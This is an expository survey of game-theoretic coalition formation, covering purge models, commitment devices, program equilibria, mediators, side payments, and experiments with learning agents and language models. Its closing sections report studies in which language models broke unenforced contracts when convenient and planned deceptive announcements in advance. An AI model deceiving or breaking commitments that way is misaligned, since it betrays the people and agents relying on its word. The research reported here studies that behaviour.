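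Adding a fourth member, Ten, raises the total power to 22, so a group needs more than 11 to rule. Ten cannot rule alone, but he would have more than half the power in any smaller group that included him, even one with both Four and Five. The others therefore refuse to side with him. Three, Four and Five have 12 together and will not purge one another, so they expel Ten, the strongest member. Three's share of the prize rises from 14 per cent to 25 per cent.

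With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest member survives. The total is 23, so any three of the four can expel the other one. These are the possible trios:

| Trio | Total power | Share of the strongest | Can the strongest expel the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7 | 13 | 54% | Yes |
| 2, 4, 10 | 16 | 63% | Yes |
| 2, 7, 10 | 19 | 53% | Yes |
| 4, 7, 10 | 21 | 48% | No |

Only Four, Seven and Ten can trust one another, so they expel Two.

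### The general rule

Acemoglu and colleagues start from axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable prediction should meet. The ultimate ruling coalition must consist of current members and have enough power to expel the rest. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that applying the same rule to it again removes nobody. Its members must not prefer another coalition that meets these conditions.

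Any two winning coalitions share at least one member, because each has more than half the power. A shared member gets his own power divided by the coalition's total, so he prefers the weaker coalition. The other members of the stronger coalition cannot win without the shared members.

Write $\gamma_i$ for member $i$'s power and $\phi(X)$ for the ultimate ruling coalition that emerges from $X$. Then

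$$\phi(X) = \arg\min_{Y} \Big\{ \sum_{i \in Y} \gamma_i \;:\; Y = X, \text{ or } Y \subsetneq X \text{ wins in } X \text{ and } \phi(Y) = Y \Big\}.$$

The calculation begins with single members, who are always stable, and works up through larger groups. A coalition survives intact only if no smaller group within it is both stable and strong enough to expel the rest. If several groups meet both conditions, the least powerful one takes over. The answer is unique if no two coalitions have exactly the same power.

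The recursion resembles the one for coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which also ignores plans that some of the deviators would abandon. The objection that deviators might recruit outsiders does not apply here, because a purge removes the outsiders from the game.

Bargaining produces the same coalition. *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) describes a version in which a randomly chosen member proposes a coalition strong enough to win. The proposed coalition's members vote in turn, and everyone outside it counts as voting no. If the yes votes win, the outsiders leave and the remaining members start again. If they lose, a member who has not yet proposed a coalition gets a turn. If every proposal fails, the current coalition stays in power.

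Suppose Ten has the first turn and proposes to rule with Five. Five votes no, because Ten would expel him next. When Three, Four or Five gets a turn, he proposes that the three of them rule together, and the other two accept. If each purge slightly reduces payoffs, the subgame-perfect equilibrium always leads to the ultimate ruling coalition in at most one purge.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that the result matches the core of a related cooperative game without side payments. The earlier majority vote had an empty core, but here the shares are fixed, so an excluded member cannot offer one of the winners a better deal.

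### Sizes that last

Suppose all members have nearly equal power and decide by majority. A trio is stable, as we have seen. Among four, five or six members, at least one trio has more than half the power, and the weakest such trio expels everyone else. Among seven, a trio has only about 3/7 of the power. A group of four, five or six could win, but it would then shrink to three. The members who would be expelled therefore refuse to join, and all seven stay.

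The next stable size is 15, the smallest group in which seven members are less than half. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, so the sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

Raising the threshold for a purge does not always produce a larger ruling coalition. Under majority rule, Three, Four and Five all stay. If a purge requires more than 60 per cent of the power, Four and Five can still expel Three, because together they have 75 per cent. Five would then have only 56 per cent of the pair's power, which is too little to expel Four, so Four can help expel Three without being purged next. At a threshold of 80 per cent, Four and Five cannot expel Three, and all three stay again.

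A higher threshold can also change who is expelled. Among Three, Four, Five and Ten, a threshold of 60 per cent saves Ten, because the other three have only 55 per cent of the power. Three and Four can now safely join Ten in expelling Five, because Ten has only 59 per cent of the remaining power and can't expel them on his own.

Small differences in power matter too. Under majority rule, Seven gets a third of the prize when he rules with Four and Ten. If Seven's power fell to 5.9, he could no longer dominate Two and Four, so the three would expel Ten and Seven's share would rise to almost half. Jandoc and Juarez point out that a powerful member might therefore want to give up some power. If Ten could credibly reduce his power to 4.5 before bargaining with Three, Four and Five, he would rule with Three and Four and get 39 per cent of the prize instead of nothing.

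### When winners grow stronger

The model holds each member's power fixed, but a ruler can use the state's money to buy weapons and supporters. In *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, Jandoc (2016) lets the winners divide a prize in every round and adds each member's share to his power. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) study the same kind of accumulation.

If members divide the prize in proportion to their power, accumulation does not change which coalitions survive, as long as the losers are gone. Every member's power grows at the same rate, so their relative power stays the same.

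If coalition members divide the prize equally, the weaker members gain power relative to the stronger ones. Jandoc's example has four members with powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10, and a prize of 3 per round. Under proportional sharing, all four must stay, because every trio contains someone who could expel the other two. Under equal sharing, the three strongest can expel the weakest. After one round their powers are 2.5, 9 and 11, and the strongest can no longer defeat the other two.

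This assumes that the trio divides the first prize before anyone can attempt another purge, since the strongest member starts with 10 of the trio's 19.5 and could otherwise expel the other two immediately. The prize must also be large enough. If it is 1.2, the strongest member has 10.4 after the first round and the other two together have 10.3, so he expels them.

As equal sharing continues, the members' powers become almost equal, and only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. In some societies, no winning coalition can last. Jandoc gives an example for which the theory makes no prediction. Eight members with powers of 20, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 and 5 share a prize of 10. The three strongest have 49 of the 100, just too little to win. In any winning coalition of four to seven members, three of them can expel the rest after the first prize. If all eight stay, their powers converge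 until seven can expel the eighth.

Power accumulation may help explain why some juntas do not last. Jandoc cites Gordon Tullock's argument that a junta without firm rules for sharing power will degenerate into a dictatorship as one member gains power over the others.

The Soviet Politburo after Lenin's death fits that pattern better than it fits the model with fixed powers. In mid-1924 it had seven full members. The model predicts no purge under majority rule if their powers were about equal, and at most one if they were not. Instead, Stalin sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin's group. By the end of 1940, Stalin was the only one of the seven still alive. His regime had executed four of the others, Tomsky had killed himself, and a Soviet agent had murdered Trotsky.

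As general secretary, Stalin controlled party appointments, so his power probably grew between purges. His allies may also have underestimated him. Nobody can measure how powerful each man was at each stage, so the case illustrates the problem without providing much of a test.

### When losers stay in the game

Some defeated politicians survive. According to Jandoc, a later paper by the same three economists finds that if losers keep their votes, the winning coalition with the least power rules. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, Two and Ten would rule together, since they have 12 of the 23. Ten cannot drop Two, because the others can still vote against Ten. Two's place is therefore secure, although he was the one purged when purges were permanent.

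If powers also grow, the result again depends on how the winners divide the prize. Under equal sharing, the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In Jandoc's example with powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10, the two strongest can rule together because the losers' 2.5 still counts against either of them. The stronger partner starts with 10 against the other three's combined 10.5, and equal sharing preserves that gap.

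Under proportional sharing, the two weakest members may keep changing sides. They first join the member with 8 against the member with 10. After one round, their partner has grown to about 10.3, so they can get a larger share by leaving him for the rival who still has 10. Once that rival has grown, they switch back. Jandoc proves that no rule for selecting coalitions meets all his conditions in this case. One condition is that members with no power should not affect the result.

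### Impatience, uncertainty and disagreement

Members may also care about what they earn before the next purge. Suppose Three, Four and Five divide a prize in every period and discount the future by a factor δ. Three gets 1/4 per period if they all stay. If he helps Four to expel Five, he gets 3/7 for one period and then nothing. He refuses if

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \ge (1-\delta)\,\tfrac{3}{7}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{5}{12}.$$

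The other possible pairs require less patience to deter, so the trio lasts if δ is at least 5/12, or about 0.42.

Even very patient members cannot save Ten with a scapegoat strategy of the kind Ali and Liu describe. For example, they might threaten to expel Three if he helps expel Ten. Four and Five would have to carry out the threat, but Four would refuse because Five would then expel him. The threat might work if the others could reduce Three's share of the prize instead, but the model fixes the shares.

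For the coalition to survive, members must also know how powerful the others are. Suppose three members are almost equal and nobody knows who is strongest. If two of them expel the third, each has an even chance of being the stronger one and taking everything. Each therefore expects half the prize on average instead of a third, so they go ahead with the purge unless the risk of losing deters them. The three are safe only when, in every possible pair, one member can see that he would be purged next.

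Under other sharing rules, members may disagree about which coalition is best. Jandoc considers six members, three with powers of 29, 26.5 and 20, and three with about 2.4 each. Under equal sharing, the three strongest rule, because a small coalition gives each of them a larger share. Under proportional sharing, everyone except the strongest rules, because that coalition has less total power. If the members instead divide 45 per cent of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to power, the member with 26.5 prefers the five-member coalition, while the member with 20 slightly prefers the three-member one. The rule that the least powerful stable coalition wins then no longer determines which coalition rules.

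The model also leaves out threats from outside the ruling group. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) consider mass protests and revolutions as well as palace coups. A ruling coalition that has purged members until it has only the minimum power it needs may struggle to survive a revolt.

### Purges in the laboratory

Jandoc and Juarez tested the theory with 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii. In each game, three randomly matched students were randomly assigned powers of 20, 35 and 45 and bargained over a pot of money, usually \$5. The rules followed the bargaining game above, and a student left alone in power took the whole pot. Over 11 sessions, the students played 624 games, including 88 practice games.

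The theory predicts that all three students will always share power. In the first few paid games, one student took everything more than half the time. All three shared power in about 30 per cent of the early paid games and about 40 per cent of the later ones. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the rate did not exceed 50 per cent in any round.

Many of the weakest students did not foresee the next purge. They accepted about 40 per cent of invitations to form a pair, and 34 per cent of their own opening proposals were to rule with the student who had 35. When such a pair formed, its stronger member expelled the weakest student 79 per cent of the time.

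The stronger students took advantage of this. Those with 35 opened by proposing a pair with the weakest student 73 per cent of the time. They earned an average of \$2.84 when they did this and \$1.80 when they proposed that all three rule.

They lost almost nothing if the proposal failed. The payoffs that Jandoc and Juarez report imply that a student with 35 still earned about \$1.82 on average after a rejection, because the group often went on to share power. The theory predicts that nobody will propose such a pair, since the weaker partner would refuse. But when proposers risk losing so little, even a small chance that the partner will accept by mistake is a good reason to try.

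Jandoc and Juarez also classified the students by the strategy their choices most resembled. The share closest to the equilibrium strategy rose from 41 per cent in the early games to 55 per cent in the later ones, while the share closest to a short-sighted strategy fell from 29 to 19 per cent. The rest mostly made the choices that were best for them given how other people actually played.

In some sessions, the last game had a larger pot. All three students shared power in 62 per cent of the last games with a \$50 pot, compared with 40 per cent of those with \$5 or \$20. Jandoc and Juarez call this difference significant, based on a regression that uses all 624 individual games. The difference is not significant in their test that treats each session as a single observation (p = 0.26). Only five sessions had the \$50 pot, so the effect of higher stakes remains uncertain.

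Some pairs also lasted when, under the theory, they should have broken up. In the later games, pairs formed at the proposal of a student with 45 to the weakest student survived about 60 per cent of the time. The stronger student may have thought it fair to keep the pair, or hoped that others would return the favour when he drew a low number.

Fairness could also explain the main result, because the theory predicts that all three players will share power, which is the most inclusive outcome. Powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 would distinguish the two explanations, because farsighted players would expel the strongest member, while players who cared about including everyone would let him stay.

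## How do binding commitments change which coalitions form?

In the purge model with players of power 2, 4, 7 and 10, Two and Ten together have a majority. But Ten cannot make a binding promise to keep Two and would expel him once the others were gone, so Four, Seven and Ten rule instead. A *commitment device* is a contract, mediator, program or protocol that makes a player's promise binding. If Ten could use one to guarantee Two's place, the pair would expel Four and Seven. Ten's share of the prize would rise from 48 to 83 per cent, and Two would get 17 per cent instead of nothing.

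Neither of them could do better in another coalition, because their combined 12 is the smallest total above half of 23. Commitment therefore leaves two members out instead of one.

Binding promises let members consider every winning coalition, rather than only those that would survive later purges. The coalition they choose therefore never has more power than the one they would choose without such promises, although it may have more members. Three, Four and Five would all stay without binding promises, but with them Three and Four could commit to each other and expel Five. If Ten joins those three, they expel him with or without binding promises.

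*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) takes up Tullock's argument about juntas that lack strong institutions. In the example with Two and Ten, strong institutions would protect the members of the ruling coalition from one another, but they would also make the coalition smaller. This result depends on the shares being fixed. If members could bargain over the prize, no division would be safe, as in the majority vote.

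Commitment can also sustain a wider agreement. In the game of A, B and C, all three prefer (A1, B1, C1) to (A2, B2, C2), but A and B would break the better agreement by switching together. If C can see that A and B have bound themselves to A1 and B1, she plays C1. A and B then get 0 each instead of −1, and C gets 10 instead of 5.

Whether a contract stops A and B from switching together depends on who receives the fines and who can cancel it. If A and B each had to pay the other a fine for switching, the fines would offset each other when both switched, and each would still gain 1. A fine of 2 each, payable to C, would deter them, but only if they couldn't cancel the contract without C's consent.

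### Programs that read one another

Software agents might bind themselves by showing each other their code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before it chooses an action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each then gets a payoff of 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once.

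Requiring identical code is fragile, since a harmless difference in spelling would lead to defection. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true, so by the theorem it is provable.

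The general result is a folk theorem for games played once. Programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on him.

Program equilibrium requires only that no single player gain by changing his program, but programs can sometimes deter groups too. Suppose each of the three partners deciding whether to stay in their firm submits a program that stays if all three programs are identical and leaves otherwise. If two partners switch to programs that leave, the third partner's program reads theirs and leaves too, so the two get 1 each instead of the 3 they hoped for. No other joint change would benefit both. In the majority vote, by contrast, the third player's program can read the other two players' plan to take everything but cannot stop it with only one vote.

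Reading code is also harder than the theory assumes. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, and an agent can learn very little about how a neural network will behave from its parameters. Lin and colleagues use language models to read agents' source code and infer how the agents are likely to behave. This makes reading code more practical, but an agent that misreads a program may cooperate with a cheat.

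*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) adds that someone might change the code after the others have inspected it. One remedy is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. But researchers have extracted secrets from such systems, for example by measuring how they use memory.

Schlegel and Sun are mainly interested in using this hardware to make agents forget. A buyer's agent could inspect a secret and delete it unless the buyer agrees to pay, so the seller could show it safely. But punishment in repeated games depends on memory, so an agent that deleted the record of a breach could not punish it.

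### Mediators who act for those who delegate

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that asks players for the right to act on their behalf. Players may refuse and choose their own actions. In the simplest version, the mediator announces in advance what it will do for each possible group of players who delegate. The result is a *mediated equilibrium* if no player gains by withdrawing alone, and a *strong mediated equilibrium* if no coalition can deviate so that all its members gain.

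*Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, both players get 2 by delegating, while a player who withdraws alone gets at most 0. They also cannot both get more than 2 by deviating together, so mutual delegation is a strong equilibrium.

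Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example with more players in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. Suppose ten people each have to run a job on one of two machines. The slow machine always delays each job by 1.1 units. The fast one causes no delay if at most nine people use it, but delays each job by 1 unit if all ten do. The fast machine is always better for each individual, so everyone uses it and every job is delayed by 1 unit.

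If all ten people delegate, a mediator can pick one at random for the slow machine, which lowers the average cost to 0.11. If anyone withdraws, the mediator sends all the remaining jobs to the fast machine. Someone who withdraws alone then has a cost of at least 1. A group that withdraws can keep the fast machine's cost at zero only by sending one of its own members to the slow one. Even if the group chooses that member by lottery, fewer than ten people share the slow machine's cost of 1.1, so their average cost is more than 0.11.

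Davis and colleagues report that Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a general theorem about mediated equilibria that withstand deviations by coalitions. It implies that a mediator can achieve the best total outcome in any symmetric game, where all players have the same options and incentives. This can fail when players are unequal. For two jobs of different sizes on machines whose delays are proportional to their load, the best mediated equilibrium can be up to 21 per cent worse than the best possible outcome.

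Whether a mediator can protect the players who remain also depends on the game and on what the mediator knows. In the majority vote, two players who withdraw can still outvote the mediator. In other games, the mediator could protect the remaining players if it had more information. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, they get 100 each, and otherwise the two who match get 150 each. Two players who withdraw can both pick the side the mediator is less likely to choose for the third, which gives them at least 125 each on average. If the mediator sees their choice before choosing for the third player, it can copy them, and everyone gets 100.

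*Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) compares mediators with different information and finds a class of them that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against coalitions in many games. *Mediators and Truthful Voting* (Peleg and Procaccia, 2020) identifies voting rules under which a mediator can make honest voting an equilibrium, whatever the voters' preferences.

Mediators can also help a group exclude someone. The two established firms in an earlier example could not deter a newcomer, because they would rather tolerate it than fight once it had entered. If they delegate in advance to a mediator that will fight, and they can't dismiss the mediator later, the newcomer stays out. The firms then earn 5 each instead of 3, and the newcomer earns nothing instead of 1.

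### Promises to pay

A third device is a contract that automatically transfers money when a particular outcome occurs. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 2.

Such contracts can also make things worse. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give this version of chicken, with the row player's payoff first:

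| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. But suppose the row player promises to pay the column player 20 if that happens. Swerving would then give her −19 against a driver who goes straight, so going straight is always better for her. The column player therefore has to swerve, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1 without ever paying the 20, while the total falls to 2. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that when all players can make unlimited promises of this kind, some games that had an efficient equilibrium have only inefficient ones.

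Geffner and colleagues avoid this by having players commit gradually. In each round, players can promise payments only up to a small limit. Everyone sees the promises, and another round takes place only if they all agree. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 0 if both choose A and −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3.

With only one round of promises and no limit on their size, the first player would promise the second just 1 for choosing B. That makes both choosing B an equilibrium, but it leaves the second player with −2, less than the 0 he gets when both choose A. With a limit of 1 per round, the first player can promise 1 more in each of six rounds, so that both choosing B gives the first player 4 and the second 3. If either player departs from this plan, the promises stop and both play A. No promise made in a single round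 is large enough to make either player abandon A while the other plays it, so both playing A remains an equilibrium after a departure.

They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can achieve any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves everyone better off than in a given Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The result uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it rules out only deviations by individual players. The players may also renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat. After four rounds, both choosing B would give them 6 and 1. If the first player stops paying then, both would rather choose B than carry out the threat and get 0. A first player who expects this will therefore stop early and keep 6 instead of 4.

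Automatic payments are just as useful to groups that want to break an agreement, such as two shops that open on a Sunday and share the cost of taking the rubbish bins.

### When colluders can bind one another

Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, analyse how collusion depends on commitment in a network that pays independent providers to store data. The providers check one another's storage and earn a small reward for each successful check they report. If nobody verifies these reports, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for everyone to store nothing, check nothing and still report successful checks.

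The network therefore inspects a random sample of reports and requests the proof of storage that the auditor should have received. If the fines for lacking proof are high enough and the rewards cover the costs, honest behaviour is the only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose fewer than half of the providers collude. Honest outsiders are still a majority of those who check each colluder, so the colluders have to store their data. But they can save effort by not checking one another. If an inspector asks a colluder for a proof, the colluder can get it from her partner then.

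This works only if the partner has to help. If colluders cannot bind one another, the partner has no strict incentive to send the proof, and Crystal and colleagues prove that no coalition of this size can make all its members better off. If they can bind one another, for instance through their own automatic contract, they can save the cost of their internal checks. A group of 40 could save at most 1,600 checks per round, or about \$0.00016 by the paper's cost estimate.

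Crystal and colleagues propose closing the gap by requiring auditors to file a cryptographic fingerprint of the proofs along with their reports. An auditor then can't obtain a missing proof later, so honest behaviour withstands the same coalitions even if their members can bind one another.

The first result is less secure than the second because it relies on partners refusing a favour they could do at almost no loss to themselves. A small payment, or the hope of a favour in return, could persuade them to do it. The model covers a single period and treats each provider as a separate player, although one company might control several. One author works on Shelby for Aptos Labs, which helped develop it, and another is affiliated with an investor in Aptos.

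### When others cannot tell how binding a promise is

A strong commitment may have no value if others can't distinguish it from a weak one. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a borrower who offers an interest rate to an investor. If she defaults, a court gives her assets to the investor, so the more she owns, the more she can credibly promise to repay. In Li's example, an investor who is sure of repayment invests an amount equal to the interest rate $r$, and the borrower earns $r - r^2$. Her best rate is 50 per cent, which earns her 0.25, but she will repay at that rate only if her assets are at least 0.75. With assets of 0.24, the highest rate she can credibly offer is 20 per cent, which earns her 0.16.

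If only the borrower knows what she owns, she earns 0.16 in either case. A poor borrower could copy a rich one's offer of 50 per cent and then default, so the investor can't rely on the offer. The two types might still offer the same rate, with only the rich one repaying, but the investor would invest less because of the risk.

But a rich borrower could then offer slightly less interest. A borrower who plans to default wants only a larger investment and gains nothing from a lower rate, since she won't pay it. The investor can therefore infer that the new offer comes from someone who will repay, and the shared rate breaks down. Li proves more generally that every type contracts as if everyone knew she had the least commitment power. The proof assumes that people interpret unexpected offers this way and that the parties deal only once.

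Information about commitment power is then useful only if it rules out the weakest possibility. A and B's contract raises the same concern, because C can safely play C1 only if she knows the contract binds them.

### Staying out while others sign

Even a binding agreement binds only those who sign it. In 2000, Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson examined the incentive this creates to stay out. In the earlier climate example with 20 countries, if four sign a treaty, each member gets 0.5 and each outsider gets 4, so every country would rather stay out and let four others sign.

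If the countries decide independently, the treaty may not form. A country that signs gains 0.5 if exactly three others sign, because the treaty then goes ahead, but loses 2.5 if four or more others sign. It is indifferent between signing and not signing only if exactly three other signatures are five times as likely as four or more. If all the countries sign with the same positive probability, that probability must be about 4 per cent. The chance that at least four of them sign is then less than 1 per cent.

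A treaty that takes effect only if all 20 countries sign would remove the temptation to stay out, but only if the countries can also bind themselves not to sign a second treaty without a country that refused. Otherwise, if one country refused, the other 19 would have good reason to go ahead without it, just as they would if a member left.

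## What have experiments with artificial agents shown?

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) added an all-or-nothing rule to games played by software agents that learn by trial and error. The rule is like that of a treaty that needs every country's signature. In each period, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and accepts or rejects the whole plan. If all accept, the program running the game carries out the plan; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

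Two agents that could commit to joint plans learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. By the end of training, they almost always proposed and accepted cooperation, and they defected if they failed to agree on a plan. Agents that could not commit learned to defect. So did agents that could offer each other binding payments, because they never found a contract that both would accept. A mediator trained to maximise the total payoff produced the second-best results. When the mediator also had to give the agents a reason to follow it, their play never stabilised.

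In another game, each of two agents can give or take. If one gives and the other takes, the giver loses 1 and the taker gains 2. Otherwise, both get 0. No plan for a single period benefits both, but agents that could commit to several periods at once learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per period.

Zhu and colleagues also tried groups of up to ten agents that could contribute to a common pool, which grows by half before the group divides it equally. If all ten contribute 1, each gains 0.5. If only seven contribute, they gain 0.05 each and the other three gain 1.05 each, so every agent would prefer to be one of those three. The unanimity rule stops an agent from rejecting a plan and still benefiting from it, but an agent can propose to contribute nothing itself, and the others may still gain by accepting. Even so, most agents learned to propose contributing, and the agents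 accepted more than 99 per cent of joint plans. Training penalised agents for proposing plans that would leave *any* player worse off, so their proposals were not purely selfish.

### Earlier contracts between learning agents

Commitment can also help an alliance against outsiders. In 2020, Edward Hughes and colleagues studied zero-sum games with several players, in which an alliance can gain only at someone else's expense. Ordinary learning agents failed to form alliances until they could sign contracts, which took effect if the signatories proposed the same joint plan.

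János Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers and no rule enforces their alliances. The agents negotiated in pairs and looked for the plan with the highest product of the two players' expected payoffs. Agents that could negotiate did better than agents that could not, but they were vulnerable to partners that broke agreements when doing so benefited them. Punishing those partners removed much of the advantage they gained from breaking agreements.

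Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) studied binding payments, which failed in Zhu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a suitable range of contracts and hand-made rules. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that under some versions of these contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient, but the players may share the gains very unequally.

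### Which groups do language models form?

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked six language models to sort themselves into groups to answer questions. The models were two copies each of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3, all versions from 2024. No agreement was binding, and in each round one model could move to another group or go off alone. An episode ended when no model chose to move, or after 30 rounds.

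The study covered 2,400 episodes, 400 under each of six conditions. Groups were stable in 41.8 per cent of episodes when the researchers only asked the models what they preferred, and in 58.4 per cent when the models first reasoned step by step. The rate rose to 73.2 per cent when the researchers used their own protocol, instructing the models to compare the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each group's performance and the cost of coordination, and then state a preference. Random groups were stable in 28.3 per cent of episodes.

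"Stable" here means that no single model said it would rather be elsewhere. The researchers asked about each alternative three times and took the majority answer. They did not check whether the preferred group would actually pay more, and by their own formula it usually would not. A group $S$ is worth

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} \max_{i \in S} c_{id} - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3},$$

where $c_{id}$ is model $i$'s score in skill $d$ (mathematics, facts or logic), and the members share this value equally. The first GPT-4 model scores 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, so it gets 0.57 alone. If it joins the Claude model that is best at facts, the pair is worth 0.38, or 0.19 each.

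No other group does much better. The best scores of all six models average only 0.76, so no model can get more than 0.20 in a group, while even the weakest gets 0.51 alone. Under these payoffs, the only stable partition leaves each model on its own. One of the study's comparison procedures moves each model to whichever group gives it the highest payoff, so it should always reach that partition, yet its reported stability rate is 52.1 per cent. In an episode that Guo and colleagues describe as a success, the first GPT-4 model gave up its payoff of 0.57 to join two others for a share of about 0.04.

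The percentages are therefore better evidence of whether the models' answers settle than of whether their groups would last. Guo and colleagues similarly note that a model that consistently prefers the wrong group still helps make the outcome stable. Their protocol raised a model's chance of giving the same answer twice from 64 to 86 per cent.

### What individual stability leaves out

Even with better payoffs, the test would miss joint moves. Suppose four agents form two pairs, but two agents in different pairs would rather be with each other. Neither wants to join the other's pair as a third member, so nobody moves alone, but the two could leave together and form a new pair.

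Liu and colleagues measured how much a test of this kind can miss. They ran standard learning algorithms whose average play approaches a point where no player would gain by switching alone to a fixed action. They then calculated how much a single player or a pair could gain by deviating, and found that this gain grew as the games got larger.

This weakness was avoidable even among outcomes that no single player would leave. The best of these was nearly as secure against coalitions as any outcome could be. The algorithms failed to find it because their training did not reward them for resisting deviations by pairs of players.

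### Does it matter whether promises bind?

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player contribution game, and two other games in which selfish play hurts everyone. The players set up a mediator or a contract by each proposing one and then voting as a group.

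The next table rescales payoffs so that universal defection counts as 0 and full cooperation as 1. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single play, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners with known records | 0.23–0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with one group | 0.59 | 0.99 |
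| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Binding payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Repeated play worked about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This fits the theory, because with these payoffs grim punishment deters cheating whenever that chance is at least 1/2. But models that cooperated regardless of the incentives would produce the same result. Testing a chance below 1/2 would help distinguish these explanations.

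These games can't show whether cooperation would survive a joint deviation. Three of them have only two players, who can't both improve on full cooperation. In the three-player game, each player gets 1.5 if all contribute. A player who withholds alone gets 2, but two who withhold together get 1.5 each, so they gain nothing. The experiment also gives players no chance to negotiate after a defection, so it does not test whether they would cancel a punishment.

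*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares breakable promises with enforced ones more directly. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares, and each has chips for only one colour. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Across six models, the players did not keep 32 per cent of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for one of the Qwen models.

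In another condition, the players could first negotiate a contract that a program would carry out. This raised their combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, the contract raised that player's score by 68 per cent, while the stronger player did not gain significantly.

Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during the game, could be worse than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with such a contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a contract in code. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but neither covered quite enough, so players still needed extra trades. Players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer of these trades, and when they refused a trade, they usually said that the contract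 made it unnecessary.

For five of the six models, these results come from a single game per board and contract type. The players could not reopen a contract after accepting it.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models often broke unenforced contracts when doing so was convenient. Telling them to keep their contracts, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, reduced breaches but often lowered their payoffs substantially.

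In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a private plan, announce an action to the group and then act, over ten rounds of each game. In the conditions with the most deception, models that broke their announcements had planned to do so before announcing in more than 90 per cent of cases. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk, which led to different payoffs from the first round.

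Describing a model as honest or cooperative in general is risky. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could keep every announcement it made in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. GPT-4o contributed 99.7 per cent of the time in the basic game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), but withheld its contribution about 80 per cent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' three-player game. The two games differ in several ways, and Tewolde and colleagues' instruction to maximise points may explain part of the gap.

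Talk can help even without enforcement. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compares pairs of agents that exchange non-binding messages before each of ten rounds with pairs that cannot communicate. The messages made play more stable. But because there were only two agents in each game, the agents could not use the messages to plan against a third.

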